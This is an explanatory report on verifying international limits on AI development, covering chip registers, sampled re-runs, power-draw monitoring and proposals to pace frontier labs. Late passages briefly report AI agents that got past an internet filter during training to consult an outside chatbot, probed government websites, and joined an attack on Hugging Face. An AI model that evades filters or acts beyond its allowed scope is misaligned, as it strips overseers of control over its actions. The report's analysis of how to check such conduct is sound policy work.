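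But the nuclear bargain has also come under strain. Williams (2026) reports in *Disarmament by Replacement* that the NPT's review conference failed to reach consensus in spring 2026 for the third time in a row. The immediate dispute concerned Iran, but members have long disagreed about when the nuclear powers should give up their weapons. Other countries could raise a similar objection to an AI treaty that froze the current leaders' advantage.

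Time may be the hardest difference to overcome. In North Korea, three months passed between the IAEA's demand and the Security Council's resolution. A laboratory working at twice its normal pace would make six months of progress in that time, and might already have trained a successor. Inspectors would need continuous access, of the kind embedded evaluators have, and governments would have to agree in advance what would happen if a laboratory refused.

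### Why the comparison remains attractive

Researchers draw many different lessons from the nuclear field. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that explicitly do so. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) argues more broadly that the world has governed global risks before and can do so again.

The history of nuclear weapons gives the comparison some support. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that only nine have them now, although the knowledge needed to build them spread widely. The United States and the Soviet Union also backed inspections while preparing for war with each other, so an agreement on AI doesn't require friendly relations between the United States and China.

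It isn't clear how much of this success is due to inspections. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* summarises a *Foreign Affairs* analysis that gives much of the credit to other causes. American pressure and security guarantees persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to stop, Sweden and Switzerland gave up largely because of the cost, and Israeli air strikes destroyed programmes in Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb anyway. The analysis also notes that AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to make the danger undeniable, so politicians may struggle to sustain support for strict controls.

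*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) goes further, arguing that the comparison raises false expectations and draws attention away from practical rules for particular sectors. That is a good reason not to copy the IAEA as a whole, but a weaker reason to ignore its methods, since rules for hospitals or banks wouldn't show whether people still controlled an AI laboratory's research.

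Independent samples, several overlapping checks and a right to visit undeclared sites would all be useful for AI, even without a single global agency. The most direct attempt to use the nuclear model is a proposal by Haydn Belfield, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, for an agreement inspired by the NPT. It would let only countries with adequate domestic regulation have powerful chips. Access to chips would be the reward for joining, and inspectors could count them.

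## Verifying limits on AI research through chips and data centres

Belfield's proposal, like most plans for verifying limits on AI research, relies on inspectors counting chips. A laboratory also needs data and algorithms, but it can copy those quickly and store them on a disk. Chips are easier to track because they are made in factories and need a building and a great deal of electricity to run.

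Very few companies make AI chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that Nvidia designs most of them, that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the advanced processors at their core, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is developing its own supply chain, but inspectors could still track most new chips from a few factories. The paper is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

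Large clusters are also hard to hide. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a cluster of 200,000 chips uses 280 megawatts, roughly as much as 200,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues measure clusters in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. They think governments could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

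### Registering chips and declaring their work

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each cluster's location and chips, and how the chips connect to one another. Governments would update it at least every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before anyone moved chips, and keep counting broken chips until inspectors had certified their destruction. Owners could keep and use their chips, but only in declared facilities open to inspection.

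Governments would also have to search for chips missing from the register. They could check sales records, electricity use and satellite images, and interview technicians who build data centres. The draft relies heavily on each country's own intelligence agencies, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

The operator of a registered cluster then declares what the chips did, for example that they trained a certain model with certain code and data. The operator also hands over a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the full records, so that it can't change its account later. The string doesn't reveal the records, but it will no longer match them if anyone alters them.

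### Re-running a sample

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early design for checking such declarations. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights from the chip's memory. The laboratory would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, ask for the transcript that explained each snapshot, and repeat part of the training to see whether it produced those weights.

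Inspectors would have to repeat only a small part of a training run to check it. Suppose a laboratory divides a run into 10,000 segments and falsifies 1% of them. Re-running 300 randomly chosen segments gives a 95% chance of including at least one false one, and uses about 3% of the original compute. If the laboratory divides the run into 100,000 segments and still falsifies 1%, re-running 300 would use only 0.3%.

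Re-running a declared computation won't reproduce the original results exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors therefore have to accept small discrepancies, which a cheating laboratory might try to exploit. Re-running also shows only that the declared work took place, not that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors must compare the total declared computation with what the cluster could have done, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's records with its stock.

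### Keeping secrets during the check

The MIRI draft would require a laboratory to show inspectors its training code and data before any training run above 10^22 operations, which would take 16 H100s about a week. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would work under supervision and couldn't take storage devices away, but they could still remember what they saw of the code and data, which are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets.

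*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a less intrusive method. Rival countries would jointly build and guard a neutral data centre, and a laboratory would send its encrypted records there. Computers in the centre would check the records against the earlier commitments, re-run samples and test whether the work followed the rules. Only the results of these checks would leave the building. Each side could inspect the machines beforehand to make sure they weren't spying tools.

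The commitments could come from security features already in some leading chips, or from network devices that record the traffic between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives only a schematic design for such a device, which would capture a cluster's traffic for later checks. It would suit countries that don't trust each other's chips.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares verifying limits on AI to the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also an opportunity for espionage. The treaty signed that year didn't ban underground tests. According to the article, AI inspections would raise the same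 problem, because better analysis would help inspectors both to detect violations and to work out secrets they weren't supposed to learn. A neutral data centre would reduce this risk, as long as both countries believed nobody had compromised it.

### How ready the designs are

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking declared uses of compute and making sure there are no undeclared ones. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle do both on its own.

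| Layer | Evidence it could provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip did | Unsolved security problems; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | How much work the chips did | Unsolved technical problems; analysis needs separate trusted computers |
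| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Information the other side didn't volunteer | Other countries can't easily check it |

The last three methods need little new technology and could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get round the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Their analysis covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it is less useful for small ones.

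Harack and colleagues conclude that governments couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Devices attached outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. New features inside chips would take years, because manufacturers would have to develop them and then replace enough of the chips already in use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing chip features that could resist a capable government would take two to five years, and hope retrofitting old chips would take one or two years.

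The estimate of several months is best read as a target for building the hardware. Proving that a hostile intelligence service can't defeat that hardware could take much longer. Harack and colleagues also say that the cost of using network devices on a large scale is unknown. The five-year figure depends on a serious programme, and in 2026 Fist, Khan and colleagues' *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* still urged the United States to speed up work on verification technology.

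Governments have made more progress on tracking chips, mainly to enforce export controls. In February 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced a voluntary scheme that an American official described as a pilot for cryptographic tracking and checks on who uses its chips (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for exported advanced chips. It has passed a House committee, and senators have added a version to their annual defence bill (Mondaq, *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*). An American draft rule from March would have exempted some small installations from licensing if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software to stop the chips from joining a larger cluster (The Indian Express, *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*).

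On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports that Malaysia will make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. The MIRI register would include clusters as small as about 1/47 of the American limit. These measures could help establish where chips are and who uses them, but they wouldn't show whether the chips were training a model.

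### Hiding 1% of a cluster

Suppose a laboratory has 200,000 chips and keeps 1% of them, or 2,000, off the register. Each can perform 10^15 operations per second, close to the peak speed of an H100, and a secret training run uses 40% of that. In 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds, the hidden chips perform

2,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

This is about a tenth of the compute that outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. It is also twice the limit of 10^24 operations that the MIRI draft would place on training. The hidden chips would pass that limit after about 15 days and could match GPT-4's training compute in under ten months.

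Sampling at the declared site will not find chips in an undeclared building. A building with 2,000 chips would draw about 2.8 megawatts, which is not unusual for a factory. Scher and colleagues are unsure that a search would succeed for numbers of chips in this range.

If the laboratory instead runs the secret project on 2,000 registered chips, Shavit's method works well. Inspecting 300 chips at random gives a 95% chance of detecting the run, as long as each of the 2,000 has saved a snapshot from it. If the secret work is spread across the whole cluster, inspectors must notice that the chips did 1% more computation than the laboratory declared. If they estimate that the laboratory used 41% of the chips' capacity when it used 40%, the error amounts to 5 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the secret run.

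Because every operation uses energy, a power meter can help estimate the total amount of computation. But the energy per operation varies with the type of calculation, so the same amount of electricity could support quite different amounts of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could fail to rule out, as a fraction of the declared machine's full capacity. With measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16. It exceeds 1 because hidden work might use a number format that the chip processes faster. If inspectors could also re-run declared work under known conditions and restrict how the chips operated, the figure fell to 0.059.

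If the figure of 0.059 held for all 200,000 chips in a large cluster, a power meter couldn't rule out about 3 × 10^25 hidden operations in 30 days, fifteen times as many as in the example. This is a cautious upper limit that a real laboratory might not be able to reach, but power readings alone can't verify a strict cap.

### Telling training, customer service and research agents apart

In training, thousands of chips repeatedly process data and then exchange the results to update a shared model. Their power use therefore rises and falls in a regular pattern, and they need fast connections to each other. Serving customers means handling many separate requests, which requires much less traffic between chips. Inspectors could therefore limit the connection speed in a cluster so that it could serve a model but not train one efficiently, an option included in the MIRI draft. Reinforcement learning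 makes the distinction between training and serving less clear, because a model in training spends much of its time producing answers, as it would for customers. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken the distinction further.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power use of a single Nvidia H200 chip in 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished between training, use of a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then tested four ways of disguising training, and a version of the software built to resist disguise still detected at least 99% of training under three of them.

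This is encouraging, but monitoring a large cluster is harder than monitoring one chip. If the software classified each of 200,000 chips once and was wrong 3% of the time, it would misclassify 6,000 of them, three times the number in the secret project. Repeated readings would help if their errors were independent. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that five workloads that weren't training, but had a similar rhythm, looked like training in at least 97% of recordings. An alarm is therefore a good reason to re-run the work, but not proof of a violation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current supplied to a chip to check the work its operator has declared.

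Research agents are much harder to identify, because running one is the same kind of computation as serving a customer. A customer's agent might be fixing a bug in accounting software while the laboratory's own agent, running on the same model, fixes one in the training code for the next model. Inspectors could not distinguish the two by measuring power use. They would need to know who made each request, where the output went and possibly what the request contained. Reading the requests would expose customers' secrets as well as the laboratory's.

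### Three rules and what each needs

How useful chips are as evidence depends on what an agreement limits.

| Rule | What inspectors must establish | What chips and data centres can show | What else inspectors need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | No run used more than a set number of operations | Number of chips, signs of training, results of re-runs | A search for hidden clusters |
| Cap on compute for automated researchers | How much compute AI agents used for research | Total use, and the size of any separate research cluster | Records of who used the models and why |
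| Ban on AI-led research without human review | A person understood and approved the work | When a job started and whose digital key approved it | Interviews, audits and access to internal records |

A cap on training runs is the easiest of these to verify, because a training run is a large computation that leaves a model behind. Negotiators would still have to define which computations count as one run, or a laboratory could report a large run as several smaller ones. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of existing models.

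Negotiators would first have to define which compute counts towards a cap on automated researchers. If agents run on 10% of a laboratory's chips and launch experiments on another 40%, they use either 10% or 50% of the chips, depending on whether the experiments count. The most practical version of the cap would confine research agents and their experiments to a separate registered cluster with a fixed number of chips. Inspectors would then check that the other clusters had no connection to the training code or to unreleased models, and would not have to read every request.

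Chips provide the least evidence about human review. A data centre could refuse to start a large job without a named person's digital signature, which would at least stop agents from launching one unnoticed. But a signature doesn't show that the person read the proposal. A comprehension audit or an embedded evaluator would provide much better evidence of that. Fist and colleagues' preferred policy raises a similar difficulty. Once automated research passed a risk threshold, it would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work, so somebody would have to judge what each project was for.

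Scher and colleagues recognised that checking whether anyone is training a new model is much easier than checking what an existing one is used for. In August 2025 they thought the difficulty of checking use mattered less, because existing models didn't obviously seem capable of contributing much to building superintelligence. A year later, by Anthropic's count, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development. The MIRI paper says that models able to substantially automate AI development would require controls on use as well as training, and that controls on use would be more invasive. An agreement signed now would probably need controls on use too.

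### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

If researchers find more efficient ways to train models, a laboratory can obey the same limit and still build a more capable model each year. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that efficiency triples each year, with a 95% interval of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. If automated research doubled the pace of these improvements, efficiency would increase nine-fold each year.

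If training becomes g times more efficient each year, then after ln 20 / ln g years a developer could stay within a limit of 10^24 operations and train a model that now takes 2 × 10^25, roughly GPT-4's training compute. To keep the same level of ability out of reach, governments would have to lower that limit and also lower the maximum size of an unregistered cluster, which is 16 H100s in the MIRI draft.

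| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until 10^24 operations do the work of 2 × 10^25 | Size of the 16-chip limit after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.1 | 2.7 chips |
| 3-fold | 2.7 | 0.6 chips |
| 5.3-fold | 1.8 | 0.1 chips |
| 9-fold | 1.4 | 0.02 chips |

Progress may also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind current language models, on its own reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of gains at the usual pace.

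The simplest response is to lower the limits as algorithms improve. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could do this immediately in an emergency, but after thirty days both the United States and China would have to approve the change. At most of these rates of improvement, lowering the limits would work for only a few years. After that, inspectors would have to monitor individual chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues think this would be wrong even if it were possible.

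The draft would therefore restrict the research itself. The restrictions would cover work that would make general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train, more efficient AI chips, and training methods that could evade monitoring. The draft would allow AI research for specific uses such as medical diagnosis. A technical body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to permit under supervision, and registered training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could use only approved methods. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations whose projects resembled banned ones.

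The restrictions on research are the most objectionable part of the treaty, and the paper largely accepts this, calling such restrictions "normally a bad idea". A ban on more efficient training methods would stop much useful science, and officials would have to set its limits by predicting what a discovery might lead to. But the argument for a ban is hard to reject if the aim is a halt lasting decades, because no compute limit can work for that long while algorithms keep improving. For a pause of a year or two, lowering the compute limit over time would probably be enough, and governments could leave research alone.

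The restrictions might be enforceable because few people do this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. Large secret projects would also be vulnerable to whistleblowers. If each person who knows about a project has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, a project with 100 people has a 99% chance of exposure, but one with five people has only a 23% chance. Intelligence agencies would find little evidence of a small group working on a new algorithm with ordinary computers.

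Automating AI research makes limits on it even harder to verify. A laboratory that hands the work to AI agents needs fewer people, so inspectors have fewer researchers to interview and there are fewer potential whistleblowers. The agents' logs could replace some of the evidence those people would have provided, if inspectors could find the chips the agents were running on.

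## Agreeing to slow down

When Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in February 2026, it argued that a developer that stopped alone would leave the field to less careful rivals. A coordinated slowdown would bind those rivals too. The developers would have to agree on what triggers it, what everyone stops doing, how each can verify that the others have stopped, and when they may start again.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper published by GovAI, describes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research, and the other developers pause related work once notified. They resume when their safeguards meet agreed thresholds. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

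Stopping a company's work because a competitor's model failed a test is awkward. The leading company's models will usually fail first, so a rival six months behind would have to stop work on models that pass every test, and might suspect the leader of protecting its position. But if each company stopped only when its own models failed, the leader would stop alone while the others caught up.

### Why nobody wants to go first

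Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Suppose two laboratories each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each laboratory then gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both slowed down than if they both raced.

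An agreement can change this with a penalty, P, for a laboratory caught racing. If the chance of catching it is q, racing costs an expected q × P, and slowing down becomes the better choice when

q × P > 1

If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must be more than twice what the violator gains. If they catch 90%, a penalty of about 1.1 times the gain is enough. Better verification therefore allows milder penalties, which matters between countries because neither can easily punish the other.

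The dilemma also depends on what the winner gets. Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, fears that in an international race "it is likely that no nation will win". If a laboratory that raced alone would probably lose control of its models, racing alone might be worth 2 instead of 4. Each laboratory would then prefer to slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same, so an agreement would need to reassure laboratories more than punish them. Persuading companies and governments that the danger is real could therefore help as much as strengthening the inspectorate.

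### The employees' letter

Carroll was explaining why he had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies. It came out on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

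The letter's signatories write that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", and that progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argue that society may need the option to slow down, but that competition discourages any company or country from doing so alone, and nobody yet has the technical or governance tools to slow all frontier AI development. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

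They don't ask anyone to slow down now. They also don't name a trigger, limit or institution, which helps explain how people with very different views could sign. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but that failing to plan for it "would be negligent". His colleague Leo Gao thinks the world must coordinate a slowdown to survive. Another colleague, Jason Wolfe, wants to start with domestic transparency about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, because the public can't decide democratically on things it doesn't know about.

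akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved the list as it stood on the first day, when it had 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About a quarter of all signatories were anonymous. An estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts, quoted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, puts the share of staff who signed at about 10% at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google. The letter shows strong support among senior researchers, but it is weak evidence about what most employees think. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. OpenAI's statement, which NDTV quotes, was the more cautious, placing the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

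Nate Soares of MIRI, the non-profit behind the draft treaty on compute limits, thought the letter was too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilisation, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers were similarly divided over whether it would collapse. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would help once recursive self-improvement (RSI) began in earnest. thezvi accepts that the wording is vague but thinks so many prominent employees would not have signed anything much stronger.

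In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identify three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. A reader could accept the first two and still reject the third, for example because the tools for slowing AI might give governments too much power. Fist and Khan favour preparations that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

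The US government already has some crude tools. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. But restricting customers' access to a model may not stop the laboratory from using it for research, and might even free some chips for that research.

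### An international body that could slow development

On 8 June, seven weeks before the letter, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called in *Built for broad benefit* for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. They wanted it to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety, alignment and society's ability to withstand disruption could keep up. Anthropic had said something similar a week earlier, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

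Altman and Pachocki expected that within a few years, AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress. They didn't say how the organisation would recognise that a slowdown was needed, which countries would belong to it, or whether it could order a company to stop. Its power would probably come from its members, as with the IAEA, so governments that found a slowdown inconvenient would have to enforce it.

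The Decoder finds the proposal somewhat awkward beside the goals in the same post, which include building an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki want to pursue both because alignment is a hard research problem, and they think people will need AI systems to test ideas and find mistakes to solve it quickly. If they are right, a ban on all automated research would also hold back the work that might eventually make automated research safe. A slowdown would then need to distinguish between kinds of research, which is much harder to verify than a general stop.

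According to Mink, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, Pachocki wrote in a September essay, *An Alien Mind*, that alignment and monitoring were still too weak for companies to go on scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He argued that today's voluntary commitments should become binding and be enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Two days earlier, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had called on laboratories to work together instead of rushing ahead.

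### Amodei's second and third steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes embedded evaluators as a first step, since they could check whether companies kept to any later agreement. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows.

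He is not asking for a halt. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology with bacteria. Current models are good enough to learn from. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment.

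Amodei's worry is partly about scale. OpenAI's agents did little economic damage in the Hugging Face attack, but he fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to require by law a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successors. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, Common Dreams reports. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the wait, and Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

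### What a waiting period would do

The comparison with a control rod is a good one, because the cost of waiting rises with the strength of the feedback loop. Suppose a new model would make research s times as fast as its predecessor did, and the laboratory has to keep using the old model for W days. The delay to its research, measured in days of work at the new speed, is

W × (1 − 1/s)

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
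|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule delays the laboratory only slightly if new models help a little, but by nearly the whole waiting period if each model makes research much faster. It also limits how quickly successive models can be built. When each model has to help build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year, compared with 26 under the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted. In the simple growth model of an intelligence explosion, doubling times shrink towards zero, and a fixed wait between generations would prevent that.

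A laboratory could still avoid the rule by making many small changes to a model. Anthropic's version applies to any newly trained model that advances the frontier, so a law would have to specify how large an advance counts. The law should count all the changes since the last model that completed the wait. Otherwise, ten minor updates could together amount to a new generation without triggering a delay.

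Anthropic also exempts safety research. This fits Altman and Pachocki's argument that alignment needs AI's help, but the exemption could be very wide. An agent that finds errors in safety experiments can find them in any other experiment, and a model that follows instructions more reliably is a better research assistant. Embedded evaluators would need to see both which model the agents were running on and what they were working on.

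### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | What would slow | Who would decide | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Automated AI development, if it becomes necessary | Left open | With tools that nobody has developed yet |
| Altman and Pachocki's organisation | Frontier development | Left open | Left open |
| Amodei's second step | "Unchecked" progress in democratic countries | Companies, with government support | Embedded evaluators |
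| Amodei's third step | Progress in democratic and authoritarian countries | Governments | Verification between countries, which he expects to be difficult |
| Amodei's proposed US law | Use of new models to build their successors, and progress by companies below safety thresholds | Congress, with an agency able to extend the wait | Tests by government or licensed third parties, and embedded evaluators |

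Only the proposed law could take effect without a new agreement between rivals, because Congress could impose it on every American laboratory at once. The other proposals address the harder problem of foreign competition but leave more questions unresolved.

OpenAI agrees that a single laboratory shouldn't set the pace. In its June blueprint, it wanted governments to make such decisions through democratic processes. In OpenAI's September call for shared rules on when to slow or stop, Lehane wrote that developers should meet the safety standards even if doing so slows the growth of capabilities. That is an important concession from a company racing to build an automated researcher, though its effect depends on how demanding the standards are.

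The most explicit conditions for resuming development come from a 2025 statement by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Under these conditions, a company could not simply declare itself ready, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a consensus.

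### What governments have done

On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. The Council can't impose a slowdown on the United States or China because each has a veto, so the two countries would have to negotiate any agreement themselves.

On 25 September, after President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the American government announced more modest results from those talks: a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The American government said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express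 Tribune reported.

The difference in names may be minor, but a slowdown agreement would depend on definitions, and the governments had not agreed on a name for its subject. An incident channel doesn't limit anyone's research, but it lets officials warn each other before suspicion grows, and they could later use it to announce that a laboratory had reached an agreed trigger.

In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the incident hotline and the White House's encouragement of further cooperation. He also wanted the United States not to loosen its export controls. The Indian Express describes his plan as restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models from theft, and preventing unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs.

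These aims conflict. China has little reason to accept a slowdown that would leave it behind and short of chips. But a Chinese laboratory could lose control of its models as easily as an American one. And an agreement limited to the most dangerous automated research would not require either country to give up ordinary AI products.

### What the pauses of 2026 covered

OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped some of their work without an agreement. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported its own restrictions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

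| Pause | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning meant to prepare the latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and other use of the most capable models with tools | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
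| Anthropic, November | Initial training of the next frontier model | At least six weeks, longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied by January |

Of these, OpenAI's September pause came closest to a general halt to AI research, because agents need tools to run experiments, but it applied only to the most capable models. Anthropic's delay was narrower, and the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 while it was postponing the training of its next model. According to Freedom Bunker, Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, had told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

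The pauses were short compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so six weeks is roughly a third of a doubling. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is a fair way to measure the commercial cost, but it is much less useful for judging whether six weeks is long enough to improve a model's alignment.

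Even the reason for a pause can be unclear. Press Trust of India traced OpenAI's September decision to an agent that got past an internet filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A shared trigger for pausing would have to be clearer, or rivals would argue about whether they had to stop.

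The public learned about all of these pauses from the companies themselves. Anthropic had also disclosed its training delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement could expose it to lawsuits. That gives some assurance that the delay happened, but doesn't establish the motive. In the prospectus, Anthropic described the delay as a way to protect the new model from theft, while a critic quoted by Freedom Bunker accused Amodei of presenting a missed deadline as restraint. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay was deliberate or a missed deadline, but METR's embedded team could find out by comparing the original training schedule with what staff did during the extra weeks.

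OpenAI and Anthropic also decide for themselves when to resume. This gives them flexibility, but a rival that had stopped in return would want to know what they meant by "confident" or "satisfied" before trusting either company.

### The race with China

Trump has rejected a slowdown. He said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Freedom Bunker. The day after his government announced the talks with China, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. His argument has some merit because Chinese laboratories are close behind. Freedom Bunker reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index in November, and that Chinese companies released new flagship models nearly every month.

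Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He believes the United States still has room for a limited slowdown, although he says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger, especially in the ability to advance the frontier rather than follow it.

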